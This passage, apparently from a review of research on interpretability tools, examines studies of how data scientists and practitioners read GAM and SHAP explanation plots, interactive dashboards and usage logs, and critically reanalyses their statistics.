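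Some of these faults distort the plots in ways that are easy to overlook. When two columns hold the same information, the model can use either, so their importance is split between them. An education bar that would have been 10 units long might become two bars of 5, both shorter than a bar of 7 for a feature that matters less. The broad categories for working hours group someone who works 31 hours a week with someone who works 59, so no plot of the model can show a difference between them.

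Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6), but this average combines two kinds of problem. Four were in the data, and participants had to notice them on their own. They did so in 11 of 44 chances (25%). For the other two, changes over time and debugging, the question itself suggested that something might be wrong, and a sensible person could answer without studying a plot. Participants succeeded on these in 18 of 22 chances (82%).

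Even the 25% overstates the participants' success, because they got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying that more testing was needed, without having to identify the fault. Each question also directed their attention to the right feature. The question about employers, which no one would have asked in ordinary work, led one person in eleven to query the three federal categories.

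Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 wrong predictions, which most people rightly thought they could not answer well. People were less confident when they noticed a difficulty, but stayed confident when they missed one. Their trust in the tool hardly changed between the start and the end of the questions (3.7 and 3.9 on a standard trust questionnaire), though eleven people are too few to detect a small shift.

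The recordings show some of the mistakes people made. One GAM user, P9, saw the spike and said that age 38 had the highest positive influence on income, adding, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." P9 mistook a fact about the model for a fact about income. Under the lenient scoring rule, "not sure why" might count as a sign of confusion, so the counts depend partly on who reads the transcript.

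P8, who used SHAP, checked more but was equally reassured. P8 ran a separate test comparing averages in the dataset, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, said "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7. But the test and the model both used the altered records, so their agreement was no evidence that the records were sound. Counting the high earners who were exactly 38 would have been a better check.

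Some participants also trusted the tools partly because of their reputation. P8 reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. P6 did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular tool was showing them for a reason. A benchmark score for the plots could not have revealed this trust, because it had little to do with what the plots showed.

By contrast, two people under-used the tools. P7 complained that InterpretML offered a visualization with no interpretation. P4 could not work out how SHAP calculated its values, wanted to recheck every earlier answer, and finally wondered whether it was an interpretability tool at all. P4 gave up on the tool despite being one of the more critical readers, who had noticed that the plots used different axis ranges. Many others missed this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

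Every participant had a tool, so the exercise cannot show whether the tools helped. People with only a table or a histogram of ages might have found the pile-up at 38 more or less often. The participants also didn't know the dataset well and faced no consequences if the model failed. Kaur and colleagues were unsure whether the setting was realistic enough, and they followed the exercise with a survey of 197 people to find out how widespread the misunderstandings were.

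### Experts, novices and people with chatbots

Experience might protect people from such mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which Kaur also worked on, compared how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP.

Recruiting data scientists took two attempts. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on LinkedIn and on Reddit forums about machine learning, and had applicants take a validated AI literacy test with 31 multiple-choice questions. They received 400 responses with high scores. During the interviews, however, they found that most of these people knew far less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study, so they discarded the whole round.

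For the second attempt, the researchers recruited through university newsletters, industry Slack channels and LinkedIn groups, and people they trusted. They received 290 responses, 108 of which met the criteria, and 23 people completed the study. They also dropped a questionnaire asking applicants to rate their own AI literacy, because almost everyone had rated themselves highly.

The researchers discovered the failure because they spoke to people live on video and asked open questions about their work. An online survey with the same entry test would have produced 400 records that looked excellent. The same failure could go unnoticed in any recent study that recruits specialists online without talking to them.

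The remedy narrowed the group of participants. They were between 21 and 30 years old, and most had graduate degrees, so the "experts" were well-trained young practitioners rather than veterans. Experts scored at least 67% on the literacy test, and novices scored from 33% to 66%. Naqvi and colleagues chose these limits partly to get two groups of similar size, and in rare cases they overrode the score after the interview.

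In sessions that averaged 68 minutes, participants explored a notebook with data on *Titanic* passengers and a model that predicted who survived. The notebook included several kinds of SHAP plot, and participants could also write their own code. They thought aloud throughout and finished with a ten-question quiz.

Novices centered their work on SHAP. They studied each plot closely, asked what the colors and axes meant, remembered details and returned to the plots before answering. They also readily made up stories to fit what they saw. One suggested that passengers with expensive tickets survived because their part of the ship had more lifeboats.

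This openness helped some novices put aside their own assumptions and find surprising patterns. But they rarely checked SHAP against anything else. P6 misremembered one SHAP plot as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and then took another SHAP plot, of a single prediction, as confirming this. Women on the *Titanic* were in fact much more likely to survive, as another novice, P16, read correctly from the plots.

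Experts started from the data and the model's purpose. They formed hypotheses, such as that cabin was related to passenger class, and used SHAP as one check among several. They typically read the tutorial, examined one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many then felt they understood enough, stopped consulting the plots and relied on their first impressions.

They also distrusted SHAP, sometimes for poor reasons. P19 wondered whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, but SHAP values are contributions, not rates of change. Several experts saw signs that the model had learned too much from a few unusual passengers, and blamed SHAP for it. Only two recognized that the fault lay in the data or the model and that the plots had helped expose it. Those who blamed SHAP made the opposite error from P9, who had accepted a faulty model in the income exercise because the plot was clear.

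The two groups differed less in how they spent their time. Both spent about 32% of the session exploring SHAP, though they used it very differently. Novices spent 12.1% on the tutorial and experts 8.7%, a difference of roughly two minutes. Experts, who supposedly put data first, spent 3.6% of the session reviewing the dataset and novices 2.7%, a difference of well under a minute. The evidence for a contrast between the groups is therefore mainly what they said and how they approached the task.

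The contrast between experts and novices also depends on how the researchers read the transcripts. Three of them coded all 23 independently and added the labels "expert" and "novice" only afterwards, which made them less likely to find what they expected. They did not calculate how often they agreed, reasoning that the codes were tools for developing themes and not fixed labels. This is common in exploratory research, but evaluators can differ so much that another team might have drawn the contrast less sharply.

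### What the quiz measured

Novices answered 80.9% of the quiz correctly and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues write that novices performed better, but the numbers are too uncertain to support this. The standard deviations were 16.4 and 17.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11}+\frac{17.3^2}{12}}\approx 7.0$$

The observed gap of 6.7 points, or two-thirds of one question on a ten-question quiz, is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favor to 21 in the novices' favor.

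Even if a larger study confirmed the gap, it would still be unclear what the gap meant. Many of the questions tested whether people could read the plots, such as by naming the most important features, interpreting colors or telling one type of plot from another. Studying the plots closely helps with these, and Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' scores to better recall of what they had seen. Other questions were about why the model had got a case wrong or whether it might be biased, which is closer to an expert's job. A single total score doesn't show whether experts did better on those questions.

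As in forward simulation, P9 could have answered a plot-reading question about age correctly without suspecting the data. On a quiz made up of such questions, the novices would earn points for being thorough, but an expert would earn none for insisting on validating the data before building a model.

Thinking aloud may also have raised the scores. The researchers prompted people to voice their reasoning, which is close to asking for explanations, and prompts for explanations improved performance in the 2011 meta-analysis. Naqvi and colleagues report that novices who at first called the denser plots cluttered read them noticeably better by the end, after being made to think aloud. Without a silent comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from talking and how much from practice. Novices working alone might score below 80.9%.

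Participants' confidence in their answers was again high, at 5.95 out of 7 for novices and 6.1 for experts, even though the experts doubted SHAP.

### What people want from interactive explanations

In the income exercise, participant P4 compared using the tool to a conversation. After a user makes a judgment, P4 asked, "can the tool follow up?" Static plots can't do this, but observational studies suggest that people value tools that respond to them.

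Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) provide an early example in *Gamut*. They built an interactive display for GAMs that linked the model's curves to a chart of individual predictions and a table of the data. Users could select a house in the table to see where it fell on every curve, and move along a curve to see how the predicted price would change. Twelve professional data scientists, half of them with only a year's experience of machine learning, each explored two models while thinking aloud.

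All twelve participants answered the researchers' questions and their own, and all wanted to use Gamut on their own data. When the researchers asked about interactivity, participants could not think of a way to answer the questions without it, although the usual practice at the time was to flip through printed curves. They often changed a feature's value to check how sensitive the model was to it.

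Hohman and colleagues were also concerned that participants quickly found reasons for an explanation without first asking whether it was correct. The study could not show how often this habit misled them, because the models had no planted faults and participants could answer the questions by reading the display well. The income exercise, published a year later by a team that shared one member with Gamut's, tested this with static plots.

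Gamut's participants also differed in what they looked at. Novices leaned towards explanations of single predictions, more experienced people towards curves for the whole model, and the most experienced moved easily between the two. The 2026 study complicates this division. Its experts liked dense displays for both single predictions and the whole model, including a table that compared one passenger with similar passengers who had different outcomes. Novices preferred simple bar charts for both. Experts thought the bar charts too simple or possibly biased, and novices called the dense displays cluttered or noisy.

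Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, looked more closely at which kinds of interaction people find helpful. Their 24 participants had varying knowledge of machine learning and of birds, and used explanations of a model that identifies bird species. Some explanations were heatmaps, some were lists of bird parts with importance scores, and some showed matching regions from other pictures. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones:

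- *Filtering* let users hide the less important parts of the explanation with a slider.
- *Overlays* named a part of the bird, or showed where it was, when the user pointed at it.
- *Counterfactuals* let users edit the bird, for example by changing a red wing to a blue one, and see how the prediction and the explanation changed.

People liked controlling how much they saw. Eighteen of the 24 liked overlays, and 12 said that filtering made explanations less overwhelming. Overlays and filtering both leave the explanation itself unchanged. Twenty people found counterfactuals useful for understanding the model and 12 found them overwhelming, so at least eight held both views.

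Users could change six parts of the bird, each with two options, giving 64 possible birds. An edit could alter the picture, the prediction and the explanation all at once, and participants struggled to work out which change had caused what. In 61 of 72 trials, they coped by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend building this one-edit limit into the tool. Researchers who only interviewed participants would have heard the complaint but might have missed the workaround.

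Editing also cleared up some misunderstandings. Sixteen people were confused by the static list of bird parts, in which a line through a part meant it was not visible in the picture. Six of them learned to read the list more accurately by changing the bird and watching the list. Yet participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions.

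These results are better evidence about comfort than about finding faults. Panigrahi and colleagues used mock-ups, gave people about two minutes with each explanation, and asked them to name the most and least important parts of the bird, not to judge whether the model was sound. They also warn that users might keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believe. P8's second test on the income data had a similar effect, turning a doubtful result into a confident one, and an interactive tool makes such tests quicker to run. After Gamut, it was still unclear whether interaction helps data scientists catch real problems. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues studied this in a controlled experiment in 2024.

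## Surveys and controlled experiments with practitioners

Two larger studies measured how common such misreadings are and whether people do better without a tool. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 practitioners and found that scrambling a model's explanations made people doubt the model but did not make them less willing to deploy it. In 2024, Kaur and colleagues found that practitioners with interpretability tools answered questions about a model less accurately than those without them. The 2024 result rests on only five multiple-choice questions, on which the tool users scored little better than chance.

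Both teams preregistered their studies, recording their main outcomes and comparisons before analyzing the data. This makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

### A survey with scrambled plots

The survey reused the census data, models, tools and planted faults from the sessions with eleven data scientists. The researchers recruited through a technology company's mailing lists and social media, and accepted people who rated their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 that contained gibberish or the same text in every box. The remaining 197 participants took an average of about 44 minutes. Participants could not explore the data themselves, so the researchers showed them the output of commands that the data scientists had commonly run in the earlier sessions.

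Each person saw plots from either a GAM or SHAP. About half saw the normal plots. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the global and single-prediction plots so that the features least important to the model appeared most important, and vice versa. They didn't change the curve for age, with its spike at 38.

With both tools, people who saw scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users became more skeptical than SHAP users. But scrambling did not significantly change people's confidence in the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, 18.3% rated the model's readiness below the midpoint and 14.2% chose the midpoint, so about two-thirds thought it more ready than not.

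The deployment ratings may have an innocent explanation, because scrambling changed the labels on the plots, not the model. Anyone who judged the model by its test performance would have been right to give the same rating either way. One participant reasoned this way, saying that the performance numbers seemed good and that they would deploy the model and see if it worked. The comparison also had only about 100 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

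Other participants relied on the plots, or thought they did. One person who saw scrambled SHAP plots wrote that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". This fits common knowledge about incomes in 1994, but the scrambled plots were not good evidence that the model worked that way.

GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them, and reported a lower mental workload. The survey included 40 planned comparisons (five for each of eight outcomes) with no correction for multiple comparisons, so about two would probably look significant by chance even if there were no real differences. But these three advantages appeared with both normal and scrambled plots, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The survey found them only for InterpretML's GAM plots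 over the SHAP package's plots of a different model, LightGBM.

Unsurprisingly, scrambling had no effect on reading accuracy. One question asked for the third most important feature according to the explanation, and the correct answer was whatever the plot showed, so participants could answer such questions correctly even when the plot was meaningless.

### What the score axis means

All the plots had an axis labelled "Score" (for the GAM) or "SHAP value". In the survey, participants were asked to describe in their own words what this axis represented, and three researchers graded the answers together until they agreed.

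| Description of the score axis | Single-prediction plot | Single-feature plot | Global plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Roughly half the participants described the axis wrongly (bottom row), often as the model's prediction or the true label. On a GAM plot for a yes-or-no outcome, a bar of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a high income by about 1.65, whatever they were before. Someone who mistakes the bar for the model's prediction will read it as a 50% chance. Some of the people who only repeated the title may have known more than they typed near the end of a long survey, but that can't explain the wrong descriptions.

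People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. Those with longer experience, and those who read the plots more accurately, also tended to give lower deployment ratings. These analyses were exploratory, and there were exceptions in both directions. A participant with two months' experience worried that the spike in the late thirties described one very specific group of people, who would soon age out of it. Another, with four years' experience, saw no "red flags" in scrambled GAM plots.

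Participants also expected too much of the tools. When asked how they would use the plots in their work, some listed tasks that no interpretability tool could do at the time, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias.

### Five groups and five questions

Everyone in the survey saw plots from a tool, so it could not show whether the tools helped or hurt people's understanding of the model. The 2024 experiment added a comparison with no tool. Its 119 participants had an average of 40 months' machine-learning experience, and most were data scientists, engineers, developers or researchers. They worked in an online notebook with the census data, including the false ages of 38 and the duplicated education column, and answered questions in a separate questionnaire.

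The researchers divided them into five groups:

- The *control group* had a tree-based model and no ready-made explanations.
- Two groups had *static plots*, from either InterpretML's GAM or SHAP.
- Two groups had *interactive tools*. One used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM, and the other used Google's What-If Tool with the model that SHAP explained.

All participants answered the same five multiple-choice questions, each with an optional hint. They had to choose a feature to remove from the model, find the age range most likely to have a high income, work out what the model had predicted for one person, explain why it had misclassified another, and pick a change that would reverse a prediction. They then rated their effort on a standard workload questionnaire.

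| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 19.65 | 4.16 | 3.08 | 59.2% |
| GAM plots | 24 | 3.90 | 3.29 | 1.42 | 44.2% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.63 | 3.49 | 1.48 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.25 | 4.47 | 3.18 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.64 | 4.72 | 3.52 | 41.7% |

The control group spent nearly five times as long on the questions and answered more accurately than each of the other groups. All of these differences were statistically significant. The groups using the static and interactive tools did not differ significantly in time or accuracy.

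### Satisficing and the tempting wrong answers

Kaur and colleagues explain the result by satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon coined from "satisfy" and "suffice". People who satisfice accept an answer that seems good enough instead of comparing every alternative. This is usually sensible, because it saves time and the answer is often right, but it goes wrong when people use a bad shortcut to judge whether an answer is good enough. On this account, users see a believable answer at a glance in a ready-made plot and stop looking.

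To detect this, the researchers wrote five kinds of answer for every question. Take the question about what the model predicted for one person. The tool groups saw a plot of the features' contributions with the prediction cropped out, and the correct answer was a high income. The options were:

- *Accurate:* high income, because the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones.
- *Plausible and correct:* high income, because the person's values are ones that raise income in the single-feature plots.
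- *Visually plausible but wrong:* low income, because the intercept (the model's starting value) has a large negative influence.
- *Plausible from common belief but wrong:* low income, because the person has never married.
- *Plainly wrong:* low income, because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones.

The visually plausible option was meant to catch people who focused on the most obvious thing in the plot, and the one about marriage was meant to catch those who relied on what they already believed about income. The researchers chose the beliefs that practitioners had mentioned most often in pilot studies. They counted the first two options as correct.

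Tool users chose one of the three plausible options in 280 of 470 answers (60%), compared with 49 of 125 (39%) in the control group. The paper presents this difference as evidence of satisficing.

### How much the experiment shows

Two of the five options were correct, so guessing would give an average score of 40%. The tool users together averaged 42.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 46%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

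Three of the five options were plausible, so someone guessing at random would pick a plausible one 60% of the time, almost exactly as often as the tool users did. Readers can use the published accuracy scores to work out how many of the plausible answers were correct, and then compare each kind of answer with guessing.

| Kind of answer | Expected from guessing | No tool | Any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
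| Accurate | 20% | 55.2% | 25.3% |
| Plausible and correct | 20% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Plausible but wrong | 40% | 35.2% | 42.6% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 5.6% | 15.1% |

If satisficing explained the gap, most of the tool users' extra mistakes should be plausible answers. But they chose plausible wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the control group and plainly wrong answers 9.5 points more often, so plainly wrong answers account for more than half of the gap. Inattention would also produce this pattern. The tool groups spent less than a minute on each question, and the online study paid a $25 gift card whether or not the answers were right. They were not all clicking at random, since they chose the accurate option slightly more often than the plainly wrong one.

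The gap in accuracy is also smaller than it sounds, at less than one question on a five-question test. The control group averaged about three correct answers, and the tool users about two. The "17% less accurate" in the paper's summary means 17 percentage points, which is a drop of about 28% relative to the control group's 59.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 24 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

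The difference in time needs even more careful interpretation. The control group had to find, write and debug code to get explanations, so they did not spend all of the extra fifteen minutes thinking about the model. Saving people that work is part of the tool's purpose. Times in the control group also varied widely, with a mean of 19.65 minutes and a standard deviation of 17.34. A few very slow people could account for much of the fivefold difference, and the recorded times do not distinguish reasoning from debugging or taking a break.

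The control group also had some access to explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features and calculating the values behind a single-feature plot, and a link to a package that explains single predictions. The hint for the question about one person's prediction contained the kind of plot that the tool groups saw automatically. The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing people who had to assemble explanations with people who received them ready-made.

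Kaur and colleagues suspect that reading documentation and writing code helped the control group by keeping people engaged enough to examine the output carefully. The hints may also have helped, but they can't fully explain the difference in scores, because users of the interactive tools opened at least as many hints as the control group and still scored about 41%.

Another possible explanation is that less motivated people dropped out of the control condition, leaving participants who were unusually keen. The researchers had feared that people would abandon this condition because it was hard, and they added hints partly to prevent this. The paper does not report how many people dropped out of each group.

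The experiment is therefore better evidence that ready-made explanations failed to help than that they did harm. Practitioners had plots designed for questions like these but could hardly answer them. It is less clear that the plots caused the poor performance, and satisficing is only one possible cause.

### Confidence, ease of use and experience

Among the 119 participants, those who were more accurate were less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and in their notebook and tools (−0.28). They were also more likely to think the data contained errors (0.30) and less willing to use the data and model in the real world (−0.28).

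Correlations of this size account for less than a tenth of the variation. They also pool all five groups, and the control group was both more accurate and more cautious. Pooling would therefore produce a link between doubt and accuracy even if doubtful people did no better than confident ones within each group. The correlations are not evidence that lowering users' confidence would make them more accurate.

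The 2020 survey had found nearly the reverse. People who were more confident that they understood the plots read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. The difference probably comes from what each study asked. The survey's accuracy questions tested whether people could read a plot, and people seem to have a fair idea of whether they can do that. The 2024 questions also required conclusions about the data and the model.

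*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a later study of six popular kinds of explanation plot, found that people who understood the plots better trusted the models less. All the plots showed the same feature ranking and contributions, so they differed mainly in design. The models were biased, so losing trust was the right response. Better understanding might well raise trust in a sound model.

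The findings on ease of use are harder to interpret than the 2024 paper suggests. Participants rated the static plots as more usable than the interactive tools. Those who gave their setup higher ratings also reported less effort and used fewer hints. The paper counts both as signs of satisficing, but a well-designed tool should also reduce effort and the need for hints. Low effort is a problem only if accuracy suffers, and participants were about as accurate with the static plots as with the dashboards.

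People who gave lower usability ratings chose more of the plausible and correct answers, but also more of the wrong answers based on common belief. Usability ratings explained only 2% of the variation in the first kind of answer and 6% in the second. This is weak evidence that a less convenient tool makes people think harder.

Experience helped less than it had in the survey. Neither general machine-learning experience nor familiarity with the tool predicted whether people would satisfice, though people who had spent more hours using interpretability tools were somewhat less likely to choose the visually tempting wrong answer. Experience also gives people more assumptions to fall back on. One What-If Tool user said that income rises with age, occupation and hours of work, and added, "Even without looking at feature importance, I could make guesses".

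### Does interactivity improve accuracy?

The interactive dashboards did not slow people down or make them more careful, although Kaur and colleagues had predicted both. People spent about as little time on them as on static plots and scored no higher, but reported considerably more effort and opened about twice as many hints. A What-If Tool user called the interface "extremely burdensome to navigate" because of its many colors, words and toggles. An Explanation Dashboard user complained that one small change took too many clicks. Some people avoided most of the features and used the tool only to confirm what they already thought.

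This result conflicts with what people say they want. The data scientists who tried Gamut could not imagine answering their questions without interaction, and experts who tried *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how features act in combination, called it useful and asked for more interactivity. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants preferred interactive displays of a language model's reasoning to plain text and thought the displays helped them understand it and find errors. People's opinions of a tool can differ from their performance with it. Panigrahi and colleagues found that people preferred some interactive explanations to static ones without feeling that they understood the model any better.

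Explanations do not always add to users' workload. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations for Bayesian optimization, a method that searches for good settings by choosing which to try next. Explanations in every format significantly reduced the mental demand that people reported, and those written as rules or shown visually also reduced effort. With rules, for example, average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100. The extra effort in the 2024 experiment may therefore come from the crowded dashboards rather than the explanations themselves.

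Some recent experiments have found that interactive tools help people perform better, though none repeats the 2024 design. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger that lets developers follow an AI software agent step by step and see each change it makes to the code. The debugger made little difference on general questions about what an agent had done, with a median score of 67% against 64% for the control group. But six of the 10 people with the debugger found a bug in an agent, compared with two of the 12 in the control group. The totals were the same for a second bug, though different individuals succeeded.

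With 22 people, a difference as large as six against two would arise by chance about 7% of the time on a single bug, so the evidence is at most suggestive. The result is plausible, though, because seeing the intermediate code changes lets a developer spot where an agent's work goes wrong, which matters more for finding a bug than for describing the agent's overall progress. If the study had asked only the general questions, the debugger would have seemed nearly useless.

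*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) compared an interactive tool with a plainer version containing the same information. The 16 participants, mostly PhD students with industry experience, inspected an AI model's written explanations for its answers to questions about pictures, along with automatic scores for the quality of those explanations. The interactive version let them select a range of scores and see only the matching cases, while the plainer, spreadsheet-like version let them sort the cases and open them one by one. Everyone used both versions, with different data, and had ten minutes with each to find as many problems as possible.

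Participants flagged an average of 2.44 problems with the interactive tool and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, a statistically significant difference of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). They did not open significantly more cases with the interactive tool. The gain seems to come from finding suspicious cases faster. One participant wanted to find explanations that scored high on one measure and low on another, which took two clicks in the interactive tool and a lot of scrolling in the spreadsheet.

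However, nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real, so a tool that only made people more inclined to flag problems would do just as well on this measure. The participants also knew that they were looking for faults, whereas nobody had told the practitioners in the 2024 experiment that the census data contained any. Filters are useful for pursuing an existing suspicion but may help much less when the user sees no reason to be suspicious.

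In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) addressed that second situation with a chatbot that tells users when a plot cannot answer their question. They had first interviewed nine people who were trying to understand a model's decisions on credit applications. When a plot did not contain the answer to a question, participants often made one up without noticing. For example, some judged how important a feature was from the shape of a curve that showed how one applicant's score would change with that feature. Neither a dashboard with more explanations nor an ordinary chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question reliably corrected the mistake.

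Xuan and colleagues tested a new chatbot that checks whether the plot on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and shows an explanation that can. The study was online and had 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI. One group saw only a plot with a short note, another used a reduced chatbot that explained the plot's limits but offered no alternative, and a third used the full version. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then had to answer ten questions about new applicants from what they had learned, without a chatbot.

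| Kind of plot | Plot only | Chatbot explains limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of each feature | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Effect of changing one feature | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

People took about 16 minutes with either chatbot, so extra time cannot explain the full chatbot's advantage over the reduced one. But the test closely matched what the chatbots taught. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was that one could not tell from the plot, so someone who always answered "cannot tell" would have scored 60%. The full chatbot's users scored higher, though part of their gain may come from a greater readiness to give that answer.

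That readiness is still useful, because many of the errors in the 2020 sessions and survey came from a mistaken belief about what a plot can show. But practitioners may respond differently from the mostly lay participants here. The experts who used SHAP on the *Titanic* data were already quick to doubt the plots.

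## Dwell time, clicks and other usage logs

An interpretability tool that runs in a browser can record every page its users open and every plot they point at. There is only weak evidence that such logs show how carefully people worked or how much they understood, but researchers often read them that way because they are easy to collect and cover everyone in a study. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) logged how 70 people used a fairness dashboard. Time spent on the tasks was associated with success in finding the most disadvantaged group, but the numbers of hovers, clicks and page visits did not predict how well people understood the dashboard.

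### What the logs record

| Measure | What it is | How software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | How long a user stays on a page, panel or explanation | The time between opening a page and leaving it, or the time the pointer rests on a plot |
| Time on task | How long a user takes over a whole task | The time between the start of the task and the submitted answer |
| Interaction count | How many clicks, hovers, page visits or similar actions a user makes | A running count of events in the browser |
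| Coverage | How many of the available items a user opened | The number of different items opened, sometimes as a share of the total |

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, distinguishes time spent on explanations from time on task. Someone may work on a model for twenty minutes and look at its explanation for five seconds.

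Researchers also have to decide what counts as one action. A pointer crossing the screen passes over many plots by accident, so *Expectation Versus Reality* (Ha, Kern and colleagues, 2020) recorded a hover only if it lasted at least a quarter of a second. A user who opens one plot ten times has made ten visits but has a coverage of one. Two studies that both report "interactions" may therefore have counted different things.

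### Why time is not attention

If someone opens the age curve and leaves for forty minutes, the log records forty minutes of viewing. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which tested explanations written by a language model, ruled out in advance treating time on a page as mental effort, partly because of idle tabs. Participants could switch to another tab, and the timer kept running while they entered their ratings.

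Their results support the decision. In the main sample of 128 people, median time on a page was 21.4 seconds without the written explanations and 22.7 seconds with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second sample of 63 people, who answered the same questionnaire on the same platform, the explanations raised the median by between 80% and 158%, depending on the page. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. If they had tested only the second sample, they might have reported that people study plots with written explanations for about twice as long.

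A browser can signal when a user leaves a page for another one. Verheyden and colleagues recorded these signals as a possible sign that someone was consulting generative AI. Subtracting the time away from dwell time would exclude breaks, but it would also exclude the time a careful user spends looking up a term such as log-odds.

Time on task also includes work that has little to do with the explanation. Kaur and colleagues found a fivefold time difference in 2024, but it included time spent coding. They could not log the time spent on each question because the study used an open notebook.

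Thinking aloud also makes people about 20% slower, according to MeasuringU. At that rate, ten minutes of thinking aloud contain only a little over eight minutes of ordinary work. A researcher can accept this slowdown when everyone talks the same amount. But people talk more when they have found something to talk about, so a tool that helps them find problems may also make them look slow.

Even when times are accurate, their mean is misleading because a few people take far longer than the rest. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how long 283 people took to make a final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. The mean was 13.2 seconds and the median 5.9. Nine decisions of 6 seconds and one of 78 seconds would have the same mean, though none would be close to 13 seconds.

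The simplest remedy is to use the median. Spillner and colleagues also analyzed the logarithms of the times, which compares times by their ratios. An increase from 3 seconds to 6 then counts as much as one from one minute to two, and a single very slow decision no longer dominates the result.

### One action with several causes

Even with more accurate timing, usage logs would be hard to interpret because people do the same thing for different reasons. Someone whose pointer rests on the spike at 38 may be working out what caused it, or may not know what the vertical axis means.

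Some software acts on a guess about why a user lingers. *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards* (2026) describes a health dashboard that enlarges the charts a user's pointer lingers over, on the assumption that the user wants more detail. One user lingered over charts of stress and anxiety and had also reported a high stress level, which the paper interprets as a sign of investigation rather than stray pointer movement. That may be right, but the dashboard would also enlarge a chart that a user lingered over because they couldn't understand it.

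Users' different reasons for looking at an explanation can also hide a real relationship between viewing time and test scores. Suppose three curious users and three confused users look at an explanation for different lengths of time and then take a test.

| Minutes on the explanation | Curious user's score | Confused user's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 70 | 50 |

Among the curious users, each extra minute goes with 5 more points, a perfect positive correlation. Among the confused users, each extra minute goes with 5 fewer points, a perfect negative one. To find the correlation for all six, a researcher takes each person's distance from the average time (4 minutes) and from the average score (60), multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

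$$\underbrace{(-2)(-10)+(0)(0)+(2)(10)}_{\text{curious: }+40}\;+\;\underbrace{(-2)(10)+(0)(0)+(2)(-10)}_{\text{confused: }-40}\;=\;0$$

The correlation between time and score is zero when the groups are pooled. A researcher who has only the log would conclude that time is unrelated to understanding, even though time predicts the score perfectly within each group.

The result also depends on who takes part. With twice as many curious users as confused ones, the pooled correlation would be 0.33, and with the opposite mix it would be −0.33. Two studies of the same tool could report opposite findings because one recruited more confused users.

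Among the confused users, the most confused person may have stayed longest and still scored lowest. The negative numbers therefore don't show that looking longer harmed them. To separate the groups, a researcher needs evidence from outside the log about why people stayed.

### Seventy people and a fairness dashboard

FairAware, the dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues tested, shows people without technical training how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to candidates. The researchers designed it with human resources (HR) specialists and filled it with 10,000 artificial candidates. They planted several disadvantages in the data, so they knew which groups the algorithm treated badly. Women, for example, had two fewer skills on average and were more likely to have an employment gap.

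FairAware scores each group on four fairness measures. The first compares how often the group gets suggestions with the average rate, and the second compares it with the rate for the most favored group. The third tests whether similar candidates get the same result, and the fourth tests whether changing an attribute such as a candidate's sex would change the suggestion. The home page combines the four into an overall score, using weights the user can adjust. Other pages explain the measures, let users experiment with the weights, and show a causal graph of how attributes such as gender and work experience are related.

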